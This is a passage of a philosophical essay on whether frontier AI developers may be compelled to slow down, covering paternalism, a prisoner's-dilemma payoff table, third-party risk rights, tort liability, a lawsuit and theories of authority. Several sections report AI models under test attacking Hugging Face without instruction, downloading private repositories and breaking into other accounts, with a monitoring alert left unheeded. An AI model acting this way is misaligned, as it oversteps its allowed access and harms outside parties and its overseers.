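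A paternalist who defends a limit as being for the developer's own good has to say which people it is meant to benefit. If it is for the executives who decided to release the model, it is a very large intervention for the benefit of a few people who chose the risk. If it is for shareholders and junior staff who had no say in the release, it protects some people from the decisions of others, which is no longer clearly paternalism. Shareholders and staff did choose to invest in or work for the company, and most of them can leave, so their position is not quite that of a stranger whom the model endangers. But the more the argument relies on people who had no say, the less it has to do with the developer's own good.

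### Limits that protect users

Some limits restrict the developer for the sake of its users. Dworkin calls this "impure" paternalism, because the people who lose liberty are not the people who benefit. His example is a ban on making cigarettes. Smokers must cooperate for a tobacco company to harm them, unlike the neighbours of a factory that pollutes the air. Dworkin thinks impure paternalism may need stronger reasons than the ordinary kind, since the manufacturer loses liberty for someone else's good.

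An adult who knowingly uses a chatbot as a companion and neglects friends is, like a smoker, mainly risking harm to themselves. A model that helps a stranger make a pathogen is more like a polluting factory, because its victims may never have used it. Rules against catastrophe therefore don't depend on paternalism towards users, and an adult's right to take risks with a chatbot is no argument against those rules.

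Children are the accepted exception to the presumption against paternalism. Mill meant his principle only for mature people, and with a child the usual burden of proof shifts to whoever opposes protection. Dworkin explains this by children's limited ability to reason about their future and to put off gratification. He describes a parent's restriction as a wager that the child will later see that it was wise. This exception can justify a rule that limits what a chatbot may do with a 12-year-old, even if the child and the developer object. But it gives no reason to delay a model because of what the model might do to the public at large.

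### Hockey helmets

Some compulsory rules look paternalistic but give people what they already want. Dworkin's example is a law that forbids employees to work more than 40 hours a week. Each worker may want everyone to work the shorter week, but gain by working longer while the others stop at 40. The law then enforces the workers' own judgment of their interests.

The best-known study of such cases is *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1973). It begins with Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins, who suffered a brain injury from a hockey stick. Players told *Newsweek* in 1969 why they still played without helmets. Some were vain, some feared ridicule, and many believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One player said it was foolish not to wear one and that he didn't "because the other guys don't", but that nobody would mind if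 the league required it. Green's teammate Don Awrey vowed to start wearing a helmet, but Schelling noted that viewers of Boston's Channel 38 knew he had not. A column in the Taipei Times (2005) adds that players almost always favour a helmet rule when they vote in secret.

Besides coordinating the players, the rule removes one reason not to be careful, as Schelling observed. A man who chooses to wear a helmet may look timid, but nobody thinks a baseball batter timid for wearing one that the league requires. Similarly, a developer that slows down alone may look as if it has fallen behind, but investors would infer nothing about a company from a delay that the law imposed on every developer.

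When the National Hockey League made helmets compulsory in 1979, it let players who had already signed contracts opt out. The league could reasonably exempt those who objected because a player without a helmet mainly endangers himself.

### Two developers, two choices

Schelling's players face a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by choosing selfishly whatever the other does, but both do worse if both choose selfishly than if neither does. Suppose developers A and B can each slow down or race. In each pair of numbers, A's result comes first, and higher is better.

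| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If developer B slows, developer A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by slowing together. A promise to slow may not help, because either can gain by breaking it. An outside penalty helps if it reduces the payoff from racing by more than 1. With a penalty of 1.5, racing yields 2.5 against a slow rival and 0.5 against a racing one, so slowing is better in both cases.

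This penalty is not paternalistic. Each developer wants the rule, including the part that binds itself, because it can bind the other only by being bound too.

The case changes if B values racing together at 3 and slowing together at 2, perhaps because it thinks the danger is negligible or expects to win the race. Racing alone is still worth 4 to B, and slowing alone 1. Without a rule, both race, and A gets 2 while B gets 3. With an enforced slowdown, A gets 3 and B gets 2. The rule now leaves A better off by 1 and B worse off by 1, so it no longer solves a problem that both developers have. If the two could trade in these units, A could compensate B only by handing over its entire gain.

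Developer B objects to the rule, and nothing in its own preferences supports it. There may still be excellent reasons to impose the rule, but they would have to come from outside the table, which covers only the two companies.

### Amodei, Altman and Sacks

Developers have begun to describe their position as this kind of dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition urging the US government to back an international framework for slowing development.

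On 12 September Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to. Under his plan, companies would first give outside evaluators access much like an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits on pace, and democratic governments would later seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Without waiting for others, Anthropic committed only to the first step. As Infobae remarked, this lets others check what Anthropic does but does not slow it down.

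Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day that frontier AI development needed pacing and promised to admit evaluators too, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Amodei wanted the government to first waive antitrust law, which can stop competitors from agreeing to slow down together. Altman wrote a day later that OpenAI need not wait for a waiver or legislation before starting.

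David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, told both men to "go ahead". In a post that Townhall (2026) reproduces, Sacks argued that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier and need nobody's permission to slow it down. He also accused them of seeking rules that would shield them from competitors. That charge of regulatory capture could be true even if the danger is real.

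For a developer with the payoffs in the table, "go ahead" is poor advice, since slowing down alone lowers its payoff from 2 to 1. But Sacks disputes the payoffs. He argues that a company whose model enables a damaging cyberattack faces massive liability, and that customers already punish models that behave unpredictably. If these losses reduce a racing developer's payoff by more than 1, they have the same effect as the penalty, and no new rule is needed.

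Sacks also assumes that two companies are enough to make restraint worthwhile. Schelling's test was the size of the smallest group whose members gain from restraint even if nobody else joins. Sometimes no such group exists. If enough other ships hunt whales without limit, the whalers who hold back gain nothing, however many they are. Whether AI is like whaling depends largely on how quickly other developers, including Chinese ones, could catch up, and Sacks himself doubts that China would join a global agreement. Another weakness in his advice is that he tells the two leaders to agree not to build superintelligence but dismisses the antitrust problem that such an agreement might raise.

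### Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic soon did part of what Sacks had suggested, which shows that developers can slow down without permission. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no security incident prompted the decision and that Amodei wanted time to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match human intentions). OpenAI had earlier paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

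It is harder to say how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* warns against inferring much from the rise, because index funds had to buy the stock at the close. It also points out that Anthropic had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month and kept shipping its products.

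The delay probably bought the public little time. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. The effect of a six-week delay is this small partly because research continues while the training run waits. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly understates the effect, and the model does not measure the value of better security. The group expects a larger effect from a waiting period before a company may use a new model for AI research. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which the group thinks would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up as AI progress accelerates. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, and the group estimates the resulting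 delay at about two months on generous assumptions.

These figures count against Sacks's reply, but not decisively, because they come from a model with wide uncertainty and a company acting alone could choose a longer delay. Sacks is right that Anthropic may slow down by itself, but the step it took barely changes when the danger arrives, and a developer that fears its rivals has reason to keep such steps small.

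Anthropic can also end the delay whenever it likes, since it alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough. Dworkin recalls Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any later order to release him, because he knew that the Sirens' song would change his mind. The crew could rightly refuse him because he had asked them to. Anthropic has so far kept the power to release itself. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even its evaluators have access only by company policy. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but Karpf objects that bank supervisors matter only because government penalties back them up.

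In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive asks for a law that would bind the company more firmly. His request is a good reason to hold Anthropic to the limits he names. It is not a reason to impose a complete pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", just as OpenAI's welcome for embedded evaluators did not extend to the Massachusetts rule. Nor is it a reason to bind other companies, although the law he proposes would cover every frontier developer. A rival that would rather have every company race than have every company slow down has not asked to be bound, and Anthropic's request gives that rival no reason to accept the same limits.

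## The rights of third parties: who may impose grave risk on others?

A developer that has never asked for limits may still owe something to people outside the industry. An argument from their rights goes like this:

1. People have a claim against others not to expose them to serious harm without their agreement.
2. A developer that releases a dangerous model exposes people who have not agreed.
3. The developer's belief that the risk is acceptable does not cancel their claims, because only the person who holds a claim can waive it.
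4. Others may step in to stop a serious violation of people's claims, so they may make the developer wait.

The point about waiver is the most secure. A man who has drunk four pints and sincerely believes he can drive home safely still owes pedestrians just as much care. The developer in the release example may be equally sincere about its risk estimate of 1 in 1,000,000, but that doesn't reduce the care it owes to the people it puts at risk.

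The rest of the argument is easier to challenge. Almost everything people do puts someone at a small risk of serious harm, so the first step cannot be right as it stands. The second depends on the model being dangerous, which the developer denies. The last does not specify who may intervene, and a neighbour, a court and a foreign government are very different candidates.

### Mill's harm principle and mere risk

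Mill's harm principle permits coercing people only to prevent harm to others. He meant it to cover some risks too, since he thought liberty does not protect conduct that carries "a definite risk of damage" to others. He also regarded trade as a social act, because anyone who sells to the public affects other people's interests. On his view, then, the public may regulate the release of a model, although he thought it should usually leave trade alone for practical reasons.

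Mill did not explain how large a risk has to be before it is definite. If any chance of harm is enough, the public may stop people from frying chips in a block of flats, but if only actual harm counts, the public may not intervene until the harm has happened.

Mill would have allowed a ban on poison if people bought it only to commit murder. Because poison also has innocent uses, he preferred to label the bottles and have sellers record who bought what and why, which makes a murderer easier to catch. A general-purpose model also has both innocent and harmful uses. But a register deters people through the risk of being caught afterwards, and catching a buyer does little good if they have already released a pathogen that kills a million people.

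Some later philosophers argue that exposing people to risk wrongs them even if no injury follows. Claire Finkelstein argued in "Is Risk a Harm?" (2003) that the exposure is itself a harm. John Oberdiek argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that it wrongs people by taking away safe options. If someone hides traps along your path, you lose the option of walking there safely, even if you happen to miss every trap. Oberdiek's account suits frontier AI well, since a pandemic caused with AI's help would be much harder to avoid than a path.

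Neither account implies that imposing a tiny risk is a serious wrong, and the risk to each individual may be tiny. If the disaster in the release example would kill a million of the world's 8 billion people at random, the evaluators' estimate of a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster gives each person a 1 in 8 million chance of dying. The average American runs a larger risk of dying on the roads every day. Anyone who objected only to the risk to themselves would have a weak complaint.

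The million-death case therefore depends on adding up everyone's small risks to reach the evaluators' 1,000 expected deaths. Theorists of rights are often reluctant to add risks this way, because similar reasoning might justify killing one person to spare millions a headache. They don't face this problem if the model might kill everybody, because each person then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, and so a serious complaint of their own.

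### Nozick on paying for risk

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick pointed out a gap in his own natural-rights tradition. In that tradition, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, but nobody has explained how likely an act must be to violate someone's rights before imposing that risk is itself a violation. Nozick doubted that natural-rights theorists could draw this line in a principled way.

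He considered three policies towards a risky act. Society can forbid it, allow it if the risk-taker compensates anyone harmed, or allow it if the risk-taker compensates everyone exposed to the risk, whether or not they were harmed.

Victims cannot be compensated for their own deaths. Nozick noted that if an act causes an injury nobody can make up for, a rule that permits the act only in return for compensation in effect forbids it. Courts award money to bereaved families, but that covers the families' own losses, and a disaster that killed whole families would leave few people to collect. Nozick also worried that if anyone could break your arm as long as they paid for it, you would live in fear, and nobody would compensate you for the fear if your arm was never broken.

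A large developer could raise enough money to pay everyone in advance for the risk it imposes. American agencies value a safety rule at roughly $13 million for each death it prevents. At that rate, compensation for 1,000 expected deaths would total $13 billion, or about $1.60 for each person on Earth. On the developer's own estimate of one expected death, it would total only $13 million. But agencies derive their figure largely from risks that people choose, for instance by taking a dangerous job for higher pay. A developer that sent everyone $1.60 without asking would be forcing them to accept the risk at that price.

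Nozick thought that those who forbid a risky act sometimes owe compensation to the person they stop. If we bar a person with epilepsy from driving, we should compensate them for the disadvantage, because almost everyone else drives. He made no such allowance for someone who plays Russian roulette on others or uses an unusually dangerous manufacturing process, because neither is a normal part of most people's lives. Training a frontier model looks much more like the manufacturing process than like driving. So even Nozick, who favored a minimal state, gives an objecting developer little reason to expect payment for a delay.

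### Häggström's taxi and Hansson's veto

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) asks us to imagine a taxi ride with two close family members. A bridge over a canal is starting to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car, so any sane passenger would refuse.

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares the driver to Sam Altman, who was then about to release GPT-5. He notes three differences: nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new model, the possible gains and losses are both vastly greater, and the driver asked first. Häggström thinks all three increase Altman's duty to hold back. The first two are debatable, since an unknown risk may be far below 1% and a useful model offers much more than five minutes. The third holds regardless of the size of the risk or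 benefit, because Altman had asked few or none of the people whose lives were at stake.

A driver can ask three passengers whether they accept a risk, but nobody can ask 8 billion people in the same way. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson set out the difficulty in "Informed Consent Out of Context" (2006). In medicine, a doctor explains the treatment and the patient may refuse it. The refusal can settle the matter because the treatment mainly affects that patient.

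If everyone affected by a large project had the same right, each person would have a veto, and every large project would stop. Even if only one person in a billion were inclined to refuse, about eight people worldwide would. They could block airports and dams as well as AI models, and even a flood barrier that put them at slight risk.

Now suppose we consult people or let them vote, but give no one a veto. Anyone who is overruled still bears the risk and cannot opt out. Hansson thinks it is inappropriate to call this informed consent, because the right to opt out gives informed consent its purpose in medicine.

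Häggström accepts both halves of the dilemma and concludes that the medical idea is a poor fit for large engineering projects. If he is right, people cannot have a claim against every exposure they have not personally agreed to. Something other than personal agreement must be able to make exposure acceptable, and there are three main proposals.

Hansson argues in "Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance" (2003) that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, but that this right is overridden if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Drivers may endanger one another, for example, because they all impose similar risks and all gain from having cars. The release example is hard to call equitable, even if the model would benefit everyone a little. A farmer in Malawi who has never used a chatbot bears the same risk as a shareholder whose stake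 may double in value, and imposes no comparable risk in return. Hansson's test doesn't rule out every release, however, because a developer could offer better terms, perhaps by giving poor countries free access or paying for their defences against epidemics.

**Collective consent.** Häggström argues that the companies need democratic approval from elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. He saw nothing like this in August 2025. Democrats who won back Congress in November 2026 have stressed the need to regulate AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, but nobody voted on a particular model. Even if Congress approved the release in our example, it represents only Americans, who are about 4% of the people at risk. Those who lost the vote would also be exposed without having consented, so the approval would bind them,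 if at all, only through the authority of the vote.

**Thresholds.** We could let people impose any risk below a certain level without asking. This explains why nobody needs permission to fry chips. But if we set the limit at 1 in 100,000, the evaluators' estimate is above it and the developer's is below it, so we still have to decide whose estimate counts. Häggström would require developers to show convincingly, before deployment, that the risk is small. The developer in the example has not convinced the evaluators, so under this rule it must wait. But Häggström also believes no amount of testing can cover everything a model may encounter in use. If he is right, no developer could meet a strict standard of proof, and requiring one would effectively ban deployment.

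Limiting the risk of each release separately also lets the total risk grow with every new model. Häggström notes that if each release carried a 2% chance of extinction, humanity would probably not survive a few dozen of them.

The release in our example therefore fails Hansson's test, lacks collective approval and has not been shown to be safe enough. Admittedly, no institution yet exists from which the developer could obtain the approval of everyone at risk. That is a reason to create one, but the people at risk are no less entitled to object.

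### What developers say, and the Hugging Face breach

Developers largely concede that their technology endangers outsiders. In its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4. In 2023, Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". In September 2026, an Anthropic employee put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). Anthropic defended its record that month by pointing to "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

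It is unclear how much weight these statements deserve. A company that sells shares has a legal motive to mention every danger, because investors who were warned have less to sue over. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, nevertheless thinks the filing plays the danger down. Amodei's 1 in 4 estimate is about the future of AI in general, so it doesn't give the odds for a single release. A developer could believe, without contradiction, that AI threatens humanity and that its own next model doesn't. But it would struggle to argue that the mass harm evaluators warn about is impossible.

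Outsiders have already borne some risk, on a much smaller scale. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. OpenAI (2026) called the incident unprecedented and found that the models had also got into four accounts on other services. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face, and that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

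The Hugging Face breach shows why a developer's own confidence should not settle whether it may impose a risk on others. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but staff decided that the test did not need to stop. The company later acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. The breach is not evidence for odds of 1 in 1,000, because nobody died and Hugging Face is itself part of the AI industry.

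The breach also shows a weakness in any limit that applies only to releases. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. If Hugging Face had a claim against being exposed to the risk, OpenAI had to respect it while the model was still in the laboratory.

### Duties in tort

The law already imposes duties on companies that never agreed to them. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. A contract can sometimes limit this duty but does not create it, and a company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who are not its customers. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT fed her ex-boyfriend's delusions and helped him harass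 her (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, 2026).

Under the ordinary rule of negligence, a victim has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. The victim does not have to prove malice. Hugging Face's chief executive believes that OpenAI had none, The Record reported, but that would not defeat a negligence claim. Showing that every other company does the same is not a complete defence either. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost.

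The judge in that case, Learned Hand, turned the comparison into a formula in 1947. Someone who omits a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose waiting would cost the developer in the release example $2 billion. A million deaths, valued at $13 million each, make L $13 trillion. P × L is then $13 billion on the evaluators' estimate and $13 million on the developer's, so refusing to wait is negligent only on the evaluators' estimate. A jury would have to choose between the two estimates after the disaster had happened.

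In practice, courts usually ask narrower questions. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Weil observes that when an SUV driver hits someone, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Weil expects the same in AI cases, so a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability even if it should never have released the model.

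Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. People who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger must pay for the injuries that result, however careful they were. Courts reserve this rule for abnormally dangerous activities. To decide whether an activity qualifies, they consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much good it does. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier development could conceivably qualify. But they warn that courts rarely recognize new activities as abnormally dangerous, and usually don't apply strict liability to a manufacturer that has already sold the dangerous object.

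Legislatures could remove that doubt. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published a model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, that would make frontier developers strictly liable for any catastrophe their models cause. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or as significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, would remain liable for five years for harm it could reasonably have foreseen.

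### When the damage exceeds the company's assets

If the developer is worth $1 trillion, it cannot pay for $13 trillion of harm, and liability for the other $12 trillion gives it no additional financial reason to be careful.

| | Evaluators' estimate (1 in 1,000) | Developer's estimate (1 in 1,000,000) |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected loss to victims** | $13 billion | $13 million |
| **Expected payment by the developer** | $1 billion | $1 million |

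Waiting costs $2 billion. Even a developer that accepted the evaluators' estimate would save money by going ahead, because it expects to pay only $1 billion of the $13 billion loss.

An objecting developer is even harder to deter. Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, argues that liability works well when people disagree about the risk, because nobody has to settle the disagreement in advance. He also points out that strangers need its protection most, since they can't take their business elsewhere as a dissatisfied customer can. But the less likely a company thinks the harm is, the less the threat of a future judgment deters it. A developer that puts the chance of harm at 1 in 1,000,000 expects to pay $1 million and has no financial reason to give up $2 billion.

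Compulsory insurance might help, because the insurer would set the premium using its own estimate of the risk. But Anthropic concedes in its filing that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reported in October 2025, citing the Financial Times, that OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. At $13 million per death, that would cover 23 deaths.

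The nuclear industry has the same problem. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what American operators must pay after an accident. Kierans and colleagues think a similar cap could encourage AI developers to adopt rigorous safety standards, though they acknowledge that it would not limit the harm. Weil rejects the idea for AI because he wants liability to prevent disasters, and a cap mainly helps compensate people quickly.

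Weil would have courts add punitive damages for near misses, where a model does modest harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe, so that companies pay for the larger risk. He calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, courts could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but if there are only ten, they could cover only ten times that loss, which may be far too little.

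The Hugging Face breach looks like a candidate for liability, but someone would have to sue, and Hugging Face chose to work with OpenAI on the investigation. A court would also have to estimate how large the catastrophe might have been and how likely it was, and the evaluators and the developer disagree about both. The Future of Life Institute's bill would help only if the breach met one of the bill's thresholds for catastrophe.

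An October 2026 opinion piece on Common Dreams traces the problem to limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. The state grants this privilege on the assumption that companies or their insurers can pay for the harm the companies do. The piece argues that where nobody can pay, only rules that apply before the harm occurs will work. Van der Merwe and colleagues would also choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one, but they would keep both.

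### The suit to freeze frontier development

Courts can sometimes stop an activity before it hurts anyone. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a California court to do so by suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. The plaintiffs in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) are the Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. According to Athrappully's *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (2026), they want an order that bars each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best.

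The plaintiffs rely heavily on what the companies' leaders have said. Besides Amodei's 1 in 4 estimate and Anthropic's statement about insurance, they cite Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. Altman was at least half joking, since he added that there would be great companies in the meantime.

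The law the nonprofits chose is poorly suited to claims about risk alone. A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property, and a person who has only been put in danger has not. The nonprofits therefore argue that they had to divert resources from other work to address the threat from the companies' models. The California Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss from an organisation in 2023. This argument may allow the plaintiffs to sue, but diverted resources have little to do with why anyone would want to stop a model that might kill people.

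They also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the public's health, safety or use of property. Judges can forbid a nuisance in advance, but they have traditionally wanted proof that the harm is highly probable. Odds of 1 in 1,000 would fall far short, however many lives were at stake. This may be why the complaint opens with harm that has already happened, including the Hugging Face breach, unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Those incidents might justify damages or better containment, but a judge would probably have to accept the warnings of catastrophe as well before freezing all more capable models.

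In September, Florida made a narrower request, asking a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI replied that it had paused training of its most capable models, and that AI policies should apply to the whole industry and "not just one company", according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The nonprofits have sued five companies, which partly answers that objection. An order against those five would still leave other developers free to continue, although the people at risk have the same claims against those developers.

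## Authority without consent: duties that a refusal does not cancel

The rights of the people at risk leave open how much risk is too much and whose estimate counts. A legislature could settle both with a rule. Suppose it forbids releasing any model that a public agency's evaluators give more than a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing mass harm. The developer in the release example must then wait, even though it thinks the agency is mistaken.

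Suppose the developer is right and the model is as safe as it believes. If it still has a duty to wait, that duty must come from the rule, because the model poses hardly any danger. An agency whose orders created duties only when they were correct would add nothing to the reasons people already had, so the test of its authority is whether its mistaken orders also create duties. David Estlund, Immanuel Kant and Joseph Raz each explained how someone could have authority over people who never agreed to it, but they disagree about what the holder of that authority must be like.

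### Estlund: when a refusal is void

Consent theorists hold that nobody has authority over you unless you have agreed to it. They add that some agreements don't count, such as those you made under duress or because someone badly misled you. Estlund (2005), in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, noticed that they set no such conditions on refusal, so a refusal blocks authority however bad the reasons behind it.

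Most consent theorists think that some sincere agreements are void for moral reasons. They deny, for example, that someone who really wants to become a slave can do so by agreeing. So they can't say that the standards for valid consent exist only to make sure that a yes expresses what the person really wants. Estlund proposes that refusals can be void for moral reasons too. On his view, which he calls normative consent, if it is wrong to refuse someone's authority, you have the same duty to obey as if you had agreed.

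The symmetry alone proves nothing, so Estlund relies heavily on an example. After a plane crash, a flight attendant who is trying to help the injured tells a passenger, Joe, to do as she says. Joe wrongly refuses to agree. If consent theory is right, then "lucky for Joe, he is despicable", as Estlund puts it, because his wrongful refusal leaves him with no duty to follow her instructions.

If Joe only had to follow the flight attendant when she led well, she would not have authority over him. Estlund therefore considers a case in which she makes a mistake. She tells Joe to fetch bandages from the overhead compartment, but he correctly believes that finding fresh water should come first. Unless the stakes are especially high, he should still fetch the bandages because she is in charge.

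If it would be wrong for the developer to refuse the agency's authority over releases, the developer is in Joe's position and must wait even though it is right about this model. Estlund accepts that a grave enough error ends the duty. Needlessly delaying a better chatbot by a few months seems too minor to end it, as in the bandages case, but delaying a model that doctors needed to stop an epidemic might be grave enough.

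### Nobody was asked

Most people have never had a chance to accept or refuse their government's authority, so they can't have wrongly refused it. Estlund argues that authority can bind people who were never asked, using two versions of a case. In the first, someone asks Jodi to accept an authority that it would be wrong to refuse, and she comes under it whatever she says. The second is the same except that nobody asks her. Not being asked could exempt her only if it deprived her of a choice, but being asked would have given her no real choice, since her refusal would have been void.

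A developer therefore can't escape the agency's authority just by pointing out that it was never asked to consent. It may have other complaints about being ignored, for example that the agency missed facts the developer could have supplied.

### Is there a duty to consent?

The argument so far depends on refusal being wrong. That is harder to believe of a company that a new regulator wants to supervise than of Joe, who is faced with injured people. Estlund had argued that societies need people to commit themselves to obeying the law, and that promising to obey is each person's share of that work. The philosopher Henry Richardson questioned whether refusing to promise is wrong, suggesting that in an established democracy people may trust one another to comply without any promise.

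In *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson*, Estlund (2011) answers by pointing to a "compliance gap", the extra lawbreaking that occurs because people don't believe the law has authority over them. He cites an official estimate that tax evasion cost the United States $353 billion in 2001. He admits he is guessing that many lawbreakers think they are doing nothing wrong, which they could hardly think if they had promised to obey.

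Fines deter only violations that someone might discover. They could leave many violations by frontier developers undeterred, because outsiders depend on those developers to report what their models do. A company that obeys a rule only when it agrees with it or expects to be caught can withhold a worrying test result. There are so few frontier developers that even one such company matters.

A developer can accept this argument even if it thinks its own model is safe, because the commitment would also cover other companies' models. But a developer that thinks no model could cause mass harm will deny any duty to consent. Estlund would need evidence of the danger to answer that developer, and the plane crash example doesn't provide any.

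David Copp criticizes a different part of Estlund's theory, the requirement that coercive laws be justifiable to every "qualified" point of view. That requirement limits when a state may use force, and the idea of a void refusal could be correct without it.

### Foghorn and the $5 bill

Edmundson (2011), in *Consent & Its Cousins*, argues that consent theories cannot claim enough of consent's virtues to explain a duty to obey the law. He returns to the plane crash, but this time George "Foghorn" Wilson, a man with a booming voice, starts giving the orders. The passengers ought to do as Foghorn tells them, since somebody has to coordinate the rescue and they can all hear him, yet he doesn't seem to have any authority. Estlund replies that the passengers can stop listening as soon as Foghorn points them the wrong way, whereas Joe had to obey the flight attendant despite some mistakes. A developer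 could fairly ask whether a new agency is more like Foghorn or the flight attendant. If the agency's only qualification is that it can get everyone's attention, developers have no duty to follow its mistaken orders.

In another of Edmundson's cases, a rich man wrongly refuses to give $5 to a destitute stranger who needs food. If wrongful refusals are void, it seems we should treat the money as already given, but Estlund says we shouldn't, because that would permit the stranger to do things to the rich man, such as physically keeping him from taking the bill back. For the same reason, if you wrongly refuse to let someone touch you, they still may not touch you. A void refusal of authority is different because it creates a duty to obey without permitting anyone to do anything.

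This restriction lets Estlund avoid some unwelcome conclusions, but it makes his theory much less useful to a regulator. Normative consent could explain why the developer ought to wait when the agency tells it to, but not why the agency may fine the developer or block the release if it doesn't.

Frank (2016), in *Against Normative Consent*, thinks the theory of normative consent fails even as an account of the duty. If the developer already has a duty to obey the agency, a further duty to consent is superfluous, just as nobody needs to promise not to commit murder. If the developer has only a broader duty, such as a duty not to endanger people gravely, it can choose how to fulfil it. Frank gives the example of a man who has agreed to lend his neighbours one garden tool a month. He has to lend something, but no neighbour can demand the hedge trimmer in particular.

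OpenAI's position on Massachusetts is roughly that outsiders should test its most capable models, but that the federal government should do it. Estlund could answer that once a competent agency is doing the job and other people rely on it, refusing that particular agency is wrong, just as Joe can't hold out for a different flight attendant. This answer is weaker when two competent bodies offer to do the testing, and it doesn't help in choosing between them.

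### Kant: disputes need a public judge

If developers are allowed to choose their own reviewers, the people they endanger may want to choose too, and would probably pick stricter ones. Neither side has any reason to accept the other's choice. Kant argued in the *Doctrine of Right* (1797) that only a public authority can rightfully end this kind of standoff. *Three Defects in the State of Nature* (Ripstein 2009) reconstructs his argument.

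Two neighbours who have rights against each other but no government may honestly disagree about where the boundary between their land runs. Neither has a duty to give way, because one person's private opinion can't be law for another. The weaker or more easygoing neighbour may yield, but that would settle the dispute by strength or temperament. To settle it in a way that respects both of them, they need someone with the power to decide on behalf of everyone.

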